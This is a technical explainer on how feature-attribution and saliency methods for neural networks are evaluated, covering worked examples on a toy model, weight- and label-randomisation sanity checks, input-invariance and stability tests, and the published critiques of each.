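# Evaluating feature-attribution methods: sanity checks, perturbation tests and ground-truth benchmarks

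## What an attribution map claims and why it is hard to check

A feature-attribution method explains one output of a trained machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to that output. The parts, or features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a loan application. For an image, software usually draws the scores as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map. In symbols, a model f turns an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) into a number, such as the score for the class "wolf", and an attribution method turns the pair (f, x) into d numbers, one per feature.

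People want such scores because nobody can tell from a large neural network's weights why it produced a given output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map could expose this shortcut by highlighting the snow, but one that hid it by highlighting the animal would probably look better.

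Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision. Such claims can be false, and they often conflict. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations put the features in the same order. This disagreement does not imply that most of the maps are wrong, as a model small enough to work by hand illustrates.

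### Ten methods and a three-feature model

Let the model be

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 0.6·min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4·x₃

and take the input (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1. The first two features are redundant, since either one alone fills the capped term, which is worth 0.6. The third adds 0.4 on its own. With all features at 0 the output is 0.

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes slightly. At (1, 1, 1), x₁ + x₂ is 2, well above the cap, so a small change to either feature doesn't affect the output and the gradient is (0, 0, 0.4). Gradient times input, xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ, multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, much as one multiplies coefficients by values to interpret a linear model. All the values are 1 here, so the scores are the same. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added, which removes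 speckle from saliency maps. A little noise doesn't change the three-feature model's scores. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each feature, x₁ + x₂ falls below the cap in about 8% of the copies, and x₁ and x₂ get scores of roughly 0.05 each.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected to zeros of this kind. Their example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is a standard building block of neural networks. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a reference input x′ that stands for "nothing present", for instance a black image. It accumulates the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x:

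IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program averages the gradient at about 20 to 300 points on the line. For the three-feature model with reference input (0, 0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, α, α). The slope for x₁ is 0.6 over the first half of the line, where x₁ + x₂ = 2α is under the cap, and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.3. The scores are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which add up to 1, the value of f(x) − f(x′). Integrated gradients scores always add up to this difference, a property known as completeness.

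Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM were developed for images. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, it cannot identify features that count against the output. Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers contain channels, which are grids that each record where in the image some pattern occurs. It weights each channel Aₖ of the last convolutional layer by ωₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, then sums the weighted channels and keeps only the positive values: ReLU(Σₖ ωₖAₖ). This gives a coarse map, which the software stretches to the size of the image. The three-feature formula has no convolutional layer and no fixed network structure, so neither method can score its features as it stands.

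Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit j splits its share Rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ zᵢ′ⱼ)·Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. LRP therefore has no score for the three-feature model either until someone builds the model as a network and picks a version of the rule. The wiring can matter a good deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that produce identical outputs for every input and receive different LRP scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) likewise lists LRP among the methods that depend on more than the function a network computes, while Sarpong and Commey are more lenient and clear LRP's standard rules on certain architectures.

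The other methods only require running the model. Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with another value and records the drop in output, f(x) − f(x without i). With 0 as the replacement value, removing either x₁ or x₂ alone changes nothing, because the other still reaches the cap, so the scores are again (0, 0, 0.4). Removing x₁ and x₂ together as one patch lowers the output by 0.6, so the scores also depend on the patch size.

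LIME removes random subsets of the features, runs the model on each reduced copy of the input and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. For the three-feature model, weighting all eight combinations of kept and removed features equally gives scores of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The first two scores move closer to 0 as the weighting shifts towards copies with few features removed.

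Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. One adds the features one at a time in random order, and each feature's score is its average contribution over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over the sets of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the output with only the features in S present. Adding x₁ raises the output by 0.6 in the half of the orders where it comes before x₂ and by nothing in the rest, so its score is the average, 0.3. An exact calculation for d features needs 2^d such outputs, so packages such as SHAP estimate the values for larger inputs.

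| Question | Method | Scores for x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output change if one feature changes slightly? | Gradient | (0, 0, 0.4) |
| How much does the output drop if one feature goes and the others stay? | Occlusion, one feature at a time | (0, 0, 0.4) |
| How does the rise from f(0,0,0) to f(1,1,1) divide among the features along a straight line? | Integrated gradients | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) |
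| How much does a feature add, on average, when features arrive in random order? | Shapley values | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) |

### Correct under which definition

Every row of the table is true. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two columns in a bank's records, and the bank wants to know whether it could stop collecting x₁. The relevant score is the single-removal one, which shows that dropping x₁ alone would leave this output unchanged. If the bank reasons in the same way about x₂ and drops both columns, the output falls by 0.6. Someone who wants to divide the whole output among the features needs the 0.3s, and would be misled by a pair of zeros. "Is x₁ important?" has no answer until one chooses a definition of importance, and a test that grades maps without specifying a definition will favour methods that share the one it implicitly uses.

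Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here only because the example is so symmetric. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with reference input (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ and Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present this case, call the preference between them "somewhat subjective". A single method's scores also change with the reference input. If the reference input of the three-feature model moves from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), x₂ reaches the cap from the start, and integrated gradients returns (0, 0, 0.4). Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case with the product x₁x₂, under the heading "Disagreement Without Error".

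Wang and colleagues note that an attribution must divide one output among d unknown scores, so infinitely many solutions exist. The usual response is to require attributions to satisfy axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for completeness, equal scores on networks that compute the same function, a score of zero on any feature the function ignores, and linearity, meaning that the scores of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores. They cite a theorem that only methods that accumulate gradients along some path from x′ to x always satisfy these four axioms, and they prove that the straight line is the only single path that treats interchangeable features alike. They acknowledge that averages over several paths, including Shapley values, also satisfy these requirements.

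Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, conclude that the axioms are too restrictive and that there is still no consensus on what a "correct" explanation is. They prove that, for a smooth model, any method with completeness, linearity and the zero-score rule gives a gradient times (x − x′), plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, they can bound the remainder by the model's curvature.

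Axioms narrow the set of candidate methods, but someone still has to choose which question an attribution should answer. *Null importance* (2026) recommends judging each method against the notion of importance it is supposed to capture, rather than by how its scores behave numerically. That seems right, but it leaves open which notion should count as importance. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a standing tension between scores "true to the model" and scores "true to the data", and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) objects to methods that credit features with no statistical link to the target.

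### Faithfulness, plausibility and the single map

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model uses, and plausibility is how convincing the attribution looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg criticize many papers for conflating the two, which they consider dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may then be the worst case. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) raises the same concern about people who rely on attributions to contest a decision or audit a system for fairness.

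Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge a map's faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model at all. Measuring whether explanations improve people's work does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlights on content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights would not show how the model reached its output.

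Scoring a map against a hand-drawn box around the object has a related flaw. If the wolf classifier relies on snow, a faithful map highlights areas outside the box and scores poorly. Sarpong and Commey criticize overlap scores in general for this. Sundararajan and colleagues encountered a milder case with a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf, where integrated gradients also gave weight to the leaf, which may well have contributed to the prediction.

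The quality of a method also differs from the quality of any one map it produces. At the input (0.3, 0.3, 1), the three-feature model is below its cap and behaves like a linear function, so gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give (0.18, 0.18, 0.4) when the reference input and replacement value are zeros. At (1, 1, 1), the methods give different attributions. A benchmark that averages over thousands of inputs evaluates the method, but a doctor looking at one scan needs to know how good the map for that scan is.

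Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is always an approximation, so a determined critic can find a counterexample to any method, and they expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful one. They prefer to assess how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input space, down to single inputs. This standard seems more useful, but it requires measuring faithfulness, whereas a single counterexample is enough to show that a method is not strictly faithful.

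### Checking without an answer key

For an ordinary trained model, nobody has the correct attribution to compare a map with. A test set has labels for what is in each picture, which are enough to measure accuracy but don't show what the network used. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) note that "ground truth" could mean either the features that produced the label in the world or the features that influence the model's output. For a wolf photograph, the first would be the wolf, while the second may be the snow. Faithfulness concerns the features that influence the model's output, even when they are irrelevant to the correct label.

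It is hard to measure that influence directly by removing each feature and recording the drop in the score, because a pixel removed from a photograph has to be replaced with some other value. The result is often an off-distribution input, one unlike anything the model saw in training. The score may then drop because the model lost evidence or because the picture has become strange. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate problems caused by the altered data, the model and the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. Even a perfectly clean removal would measure only the effect of removing the feature, which is 0 for x₁ in the three-feature model.

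Researchers therefore work with proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary by task and model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counts more than 400 metrics for explanations of all kinds. The main tests of faithfulness follow three strategies.

- Change the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replace a network's trained weights with random ones and compute the map again for the same input. If the map barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. The test needs no answer key and removes nothing from the input, but it can only reject: a map that does change with the weights may still be wrong.

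- Change the input. The experimenter removes the features with the highest scores and checks whether the output falls, or removes those with the lowest scores and checks whether it holds steady. This puts the map's claim to the test on a real model and real data, and it brings back the whole problem of replacement values.

- Build a case whose answer the experimenter knows. That can mean planting a feature in the training data so that the model must rely on it, or writing down a model simple enough to have a correct attribution under a stated definition, as with the three-feature model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues construct such cases for black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in the nine methods they tried. The price is artificiality. A method that recovers the right scores on a synthetic image may still fail on a chest scan, and the scores are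 right only under the definition that went into the benchmark.

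## Randomising the model's weights and training labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran two versions of the weight-randomisation test, which many papers abbreviate to MPRT (model parameter randomisation test). They also ran a test that randomises the training labels instead.

### Three ways to undo the training

The cascading version randomises the model's weights one layer at a time, starting at the output. Each layer stays random once it has been overwritten, and the experimenter recomputes the map after every step until no trained weight is left. Adebayo and colleagues applied this to Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps of one block of layers each. They drew the random weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. Randomising the last layer makes the class scores meaningless, so a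 map that explains those scores should change at the first step.

In the single-layer version, the experimenter randomises one layer and leaves the others as trained. Repeating this for each layer shows which layers a method's maps depend on.

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network of the same design until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. A network can only do this by memorising its training images, and this one's accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then computed maps for the same test images from this network and from one trained on the true labels. If a method produces the same maps for both networks, those maps don't explain how an image relates to its label.

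The label test used small networks and two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). One network had two convolutional layers and reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST. The other had only fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below, and reached 98.7%. Adebayo and colleagues also ran the weight tests on these networks.

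### Measuring whether two maps are alike

Two maps of one photograph will rarely match pixel for pixel, so the test needs a measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used four.

- Spearman rank correlation with signs. One ranks the pixels by score in each map and correlates the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

- Spearman rank correlation of absolute values. This drops the signs before ranking, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it.

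- The structural similarity index, or SSIM. It compares two maps a and b in small windows, here five pixels wide, by their means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab, and averages the results: SSIM = (2μ_aμ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / [(μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂)], where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1.

- Correlation of histograms of gradients, or HOGs. One divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, counts in which directions the brightness changes within each cell, and correlates the counts. "Gradient" here means a change in brightness across the map and has nothing to do with the model.

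Ignoring the signs of attribution scores can greatly change the measured similarity between two maps. Suppose a four-pixel map has the scores (3, −2, 1, 0) before randomisation and (−3, 2, −1, 0) after it. The correlation is −1 with signs and 1 with absolute values. If randomisation instead flips each sign at random, the signed correlation averages about 0 and the absolute one stays at 1.

As a random control, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with maps of pure noise. All four similarity measures were within 0.005 of zero. The control shows how unstructured noise scores, but not how similar two maps would be just because both contain traces of the same photograph.

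### Which maps changed

Plain gradients passed. Their maps changed under cascading randomisation and changed substantially when the network had learned shuffled labels, and SmoothGrad's maps did the same. Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM also passed, since its maps changed with the weights and became more disconnected after training on shuffled labels. On Inception v3, however, Grad-CAM's SSIM values were among the highest, close to those of the methods that failed, so whether it passes depends on the measure used.

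Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues reported that, on every network and dataset, these maps did not change however many layers they randomised, and barely changed when they randomised one layer at a time. In one of their examples, a hand X-ray from a contest on estimating children's ages, the guided backpropagation maps from a trained Inception v4 and from one with entirely random weights are virtually indistinguishable. Training on shuffled labels visibly changed the guided backpropagation maps of MNIST digits, but the maps still gave positive scores to most of the digit and would look plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

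Part of this result came from a programming error. When Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) repeated the test in *When Explanations Lie*, they got different guided backpropagation maps and confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the maps identical when the early layers, those nearest the input, were randomised. The comparisons with fully random networks may therefore overstate the failure. The finding for the upper layers held up, since randomising the last layer of VGG-16, another image classifier, still left the maps identical in the replication.

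Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the absolute correlation, SSIM and HOGs stayed high. In the maps of a junco, the bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised. In the label test, too, the signs changed but the digit was still easy to see.

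The digit appears in the maps because both methods multiply something derived from the gradient by the input, or by its difference from the reference input. The background pixels in an MNIST image are 0, so with a reference input of zeros they score 0 whatever the weights are, and only the strokes of the digit can have nonzero scores. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying an input by two sets of random numbers in place of gradients. They concluded that the structure of the input dominates the product, especially for sparse images such as digits. An analyst who saw only the outline of a 0 could easily mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

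It is less clear whether integrated gradients should count as failing. A background pixel that equals its reference value contributes nothing to the change in output of the trained or the random network, so dividing that change correctly among the pixels would also leave the background blank. Sundararajan and Taly have since criticised the interpretation of the test over how the maps are processed, Yona and Greenfeld over the choice of task, and Binder and colleagues over the order of randomisation.

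### Edges without a trained model

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data, so it would fail both randomisation tests completely. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for Inception v3 and found a striking resemblance. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the most similar maps, as measured by SSIM. When they blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM gave maps that looked much like those for the full photograph. An edge map of a bird highlights the bird's outline, so a viewer who expects the classifier to rely on the bird will take the map as confirmation.

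To find out where the edges come from, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer. It slides a 3×3 filter w over a grey image x, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ max(0, (w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

where (w∗x)ᵢⱼ is the filter's response at position (i, j). Let a be 1 at positions where the response is positive and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border of the image, the gradient for one pixel is

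∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ a(i+k, j+m)·w(k, m), with k and m running over −1, 0 and 1.

The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine positions around the pixel are active. In a uniform region such as clear sky, the pattern of active positions is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same score. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the score. This happens even if the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers, but they don't show it.

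In this small network, the edge-like map is the exact gradient of the function. A map can therefore resemble an edge detector's output and still be correct, though its appearance is no evidence that it is. Randomising the weights is a better test here because the scores at the edges change with w.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

The failure of guided backpropagation has a mathematical explanation, which Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out for a network with one convolutional layer, one fully connected layer and random weights. Consider a small patch y of the image and filters w₁, …, w_N. Let Vᵢ be the weight with which filter i's response at this patch enters the class score. The patch's share of the plain gradient is

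Σᵢ Vᵢ·wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ·y > 0,

because the ReLU switches off all filters with a negative response. Guided backpropagation also discards negative values on the way back, which replaces Vᵢ with max(0, Vᵢ).

The filters that remain active all have a positive component along y, since that is what a positive response means. Their components in other directions are random and average out. For example, if y = (1, 0) and the four filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), only the first two are active, and their sum is (2, 0), which points the same way as the patch. In the plain gradient, the weights Vᵢ are positive about as often as negative, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative Vᵢ, so the components along y no longer cancel and the sum points along y. The same happens at every patch, so the map approximates the input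 image for any class.

The approximation improves as filters are added, and smaller patches need fewer. For filters of 3×3 pixels with three colour channels, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand are needed to keep the error below 0.1. They also tested a network in which every hidden unit receives the whole image. Even with 70,000 hidden units, its guided backpropagation maps were worse than those of a convolutional network with 64 filters. Much of the crispness of guided backpropagation maps therefore comes from the architecture.

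In a trained network, first-layer filters typically respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map, and later convolutional layers remove more. The result is a partial copy of the image with the background thinned out, which looks more like an explanation than a full copy would. But this filtering is the same for every class. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. The maps grew cleaner as more convolutional layers received trained weights, but once all of them had, loading trained weights into the fully connected layers at the top made almost no difference.

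They found the same insensitivity when they changed the class being explained instead of the weights. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the average distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

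### Why positive-only rules lose the class

Other methods fail for a different mathematical reason. Sixt and colleagues studied a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes back only positive contributions. (Deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, two related methods, use the same rule.) At each layer it multiplies the vector of relevance scores by a matrix Z⁺, whose entries are the shares that each unit sends to the units below. No entry is negative. The final map is therefore a product of such matrices, applied to the score of the chosen class:

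R = Z₁⁺·Z₂⁺ ⋯ Zₙ⁺·r

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix. Such a matrix has the form c·γᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors, so multiplying it by any vector v gives (γ·v)·c, which always points along c. The vector v carries everything the upper layers contributed, but it only affects the scale of the result, which is lost when the software normalises the map for display.

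A network with two units per layer can illustrate this convergence. In every layer of this example, the first unit sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit sends 40% to the first and 60% to the second. The explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and the explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second. After one layer, the two explanations are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). After two layers they are (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48), and after five they are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430). The difference shrinks by the same factor at each layer because each layer mixes positive amounts. Negative amounts can preserve the difference, which is why plain gradients don't converge in this way.

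Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two ImageNet classifiers, and with a small six-layer network. They replaced the relevance scores at an upper layer with two different random vectors, propagated both down and computed the cosine of the angle between the results. A cosine of 1 means the two maps are identical up to scale. All but two of the modified rules they tested reached at least 0.99. Even on the six-layer network, the median for the positive-only rule exceeded 0.999999. For a picture of a cat and a dog, this rule gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

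One exception was the plain LRP rule, which keeps both positive and negative contributions. It is equivalent to gradient times input in a network made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. The other exception was DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicts.

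Combining the rules helps only partly. A common combination uses the plain rule in the fully connected layers at the top and a positive-weighted rule in the convolutional layers. With this combination, the maps for VGG-16 changed under weight randomisation, but Sixt and colleagues found that the upper layers could only make broad regions stronger or weaker and could not shift emphasis to different details. They suspect that nobody noticed the problem for so long because the usual datasets show one object per image, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object.

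Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, point out that Nie and colleagues' theory does not cover LRP and Sixt and colleagues' does not cover guided backpropagation, although the two methods produce similar maps. They explain both by the fact that all these rules drop negative terms during the backward pass, which turns the result towards the input. For a random network with one hidden layer, they prove that any such rule approximately returns the input, under weaker assumptions than Nie and colleagues needed. They conclude that the maps represent the input information a model uses rather than a score for each feature. This is a more generous reading than "image recovery", but it still means the maps do not do what a feature attribution is supposed to do.

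### The same method on different networks

These explanations imply that a method's test results on one architecture may not hold for another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied both randomisation tests to object detectors, which draw boxes around objects as well as naming them. It tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors, and scored the change in the maps on six visual criteria, with a maximum score of 7.

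| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues infer that the outcome depends more on the model than on the method, but they also give a simpler explanation for guided backpropagation. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, where guided backpropagation would discard negative values, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. The top score in the first row is therefore a score for the plain gradient, although it is labelled guided backpropagation.

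Randomising the weights of Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern in the guided backpropagation maps. These maps were fairly similar to one another by SSIM because the grid recurred, although its position in the image shifted. No method failed the label test, which used sonar images of marine debris and one version of SSD. The weight test covered only 15 images, and the scores depend on visual judgement, so the ranking of detectors is tentative.

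### When the map should stay the same

A randomisation test changes the model and checks whether the attribution map changes too. The reverse test changes something that makes no difference to the model and checks that the map stays the same. A catalogue of evaluation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists the two tests as complements.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, devised such a test for the way images are encoded. A unit in the first layer computes z = w·x + b, where b is a constant called the bias. Add a fixed vector m to every input in the dataset, and subtract w·m from the bias:

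w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The unit's value and everything above it are unchanged. The two networks have the same weights, the same outputs for corresponding images and the same gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the networks should also have the same maps, a requirement they call input invariance.

Researchers trained a network on MNIST with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and built a second one for values from −1 to 0. Gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient times input did not. For example, a pixel with weight 2 and value 0.8 gets a gradient times input score of 1.6. In the second network's range, the same pixel has value −0.2 and gets a score of −0.4, although its effect on the output is the same.

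The result for integrated gradients depended on the reference input. With a black image as the reference, the maps agreed because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the data. In the one-pixel case, 2·(−0.2 − (−1)) is still 1.6. The maps differed when the reference was all zeros. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkered pattern to every image instead of a constant, and integrated gradients failed with every reference input they tried. They also made a shift from a hand-drawn cat, limited to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit remained visible. The cat then appeared in the gradient times input and integrated gradients maps that were supposed to explain the digit.

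Integrated gradients may not be at fault here. In the second encoding 0 stands for white, so a reference input of zeros compares the digit with a white page instead of a black one. If one also adds m to the reference input, the difference x − x′ and the gradients along the line stay the same, so the scores agree for any shift, including the cat. The experiment does show how easily someone can get this wrong by keeping a default reference input after changing the preprocessing. Kindermans and colleagues note that people would spot a cat in an image but might miss the same manipulation in audio or text.

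Passing this test also proves little. Guided backpropagation passes because its maps depend only on the weights and on which units are active. An edge detector passes when the shift is constant over the image, since a constant doesn't affect differences in brightness. Only PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference from correlations in the data, passed with all three shifts (the constant, the checkered pattern and the cat). Sixt and colleagues later found that it is one of the methods that ignore the upper layers.

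### Small changes to the input

Stability tests apply the same idea to ordinary noise: if the input changes only slightly, the explanation should change only slightly. A typical score, often called sensitivity, is the largest distance between the map g(x) and the maps of nearby inputs in the same predicted class:

max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂ over all x′ with no feature further than ρ from x and the same predicted class

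A lower score is better. One version takes the nearby inputs from the training set. Others create them by adding random noise or by searching for a small change that alters the attribution map as much as possible.

Unlike in the shift test, the model is not guaranteed to treat the two inputs alike. In the three-feature model f = 0.6·min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4·x₃, the inputs (0.51, 0.51, 1) and (0.49, 0.49, 1) give outputs of 1 and 0.988. The gradient is (0, 0, 0.4) at the first input, which is just above the cap, and (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) at the second, which is just below it. A stability score would penalise the gradient method heavily, although both gradients are exactly right and the abrupt change is in the model. Integrated gradients, with zeros as the reference input, changes only slightly, from (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.294, 0.294, 0.4).

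Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, make a broader version of this objection. A network may respond differently to two images that look the same to a person, so a stability score partly measures how fragile the network is. In their example, the network misclassified about half of the images altered with random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when the limit was raised to 0.06. A faithful map would be expected to change when the prediction does. Comparing only inputs with the same predicted class removes the worst cases, but the class score can still change a lot.

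To test the objection, Kiourti and colleagues trained two networks on each of three datasets, one properly and one for only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the well-trained network reached 83.9% accuracy and the poorly trained one 56.9%. Integrated gradients ranked last on the sensitivity score for the well-trained network and fourth for the other. On chest X-rays, guided backpropagation went from third place to last. They argue that the network's quality should not change the ranking if the score measures only the attribution method.

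Their alternative compares x only with nearby inputs whose score for the predicted class is within δ of the original, and averages the distances between maps instead of taking the maximum. They train a separate generative network for each image to produce these inputs. The resulting ranking of methods was the same for the good and the bad network on all three datasets.

However, a consistent ranking can still be wrong. A badly trained network is a different function, and a method could really be less stable on it. The new score also does not solve the problem of the cap. The outputs 1 and 0.988 are close by any reasonable standard, so the score would still penalise the gradient for being right. As written, the formula also compares raw maps, so a method that doubled all its scores would look half as stable, even though it would still highlight the same pixels.

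Stability can also come at the expense of faithfulness. A map that gave every pixel the same score for every image would be perfectly stable but would not explain the model's output. Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, by correlating the summed attributions of random sets of features with the drop in output when a baseline value replaces those features. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients and gradient times input were among the less stable methods and had higher fidelity.

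## What randomisation tests miss, and the revised tests

Critics of the weight-randomisation test mostly accept its premise that an attribution map should change when the model changes. They object that a map can stay similar even when the method depends on the model, and can change a lot without being a good explanation.

### Signs and blank pixels

In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a workshop paper that preceded *Sanity Checks*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights give explanations visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced this finding, for integrated gradients, to an analysis that ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels that score zero whatever the weights are.

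A linear model with a four-pixel input reproduces the problem. Suppose the image is x = (0, 0, 1, 1), the trained weights are (0.5, −0.2, 0.8, −0.3) and the random weights are (−0.1, 0.6, −0.4, 0.7). Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.8, −0.3) for the trained model and (0, 0, −0.4, 0.7) for the random one. With signs, the two maps rank the pixels (2.5, 2.5, 4, 1) and (2.5, 2.5, 1, 4), counting from the lowest score, so the Spearman correlation is −1. With absolute values, the ranks are (1.5, 1.5, 4, 3) and (1.5, 1.5, 3, 4), and the correlation is about 0.78. All of that agreement comes from the two black pixels, which tie for the lowest rank in both maps, because the other two pixels are still in opposite order.

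The effect grows with the share of black pixels. If a fraction p of a large image is black and the absolute scores of the other pixels are unrelated, the correlation is 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²). This gives 0.86 for p = 0.5 and 0.98 for p = 0.8. Sundararajan and Taly put the black share of a typical MNIST digit at nearly 80%, and they found the same pattern by simulation. Two unrelated networks can therefore be expected to produce an absolute correlation near 1.

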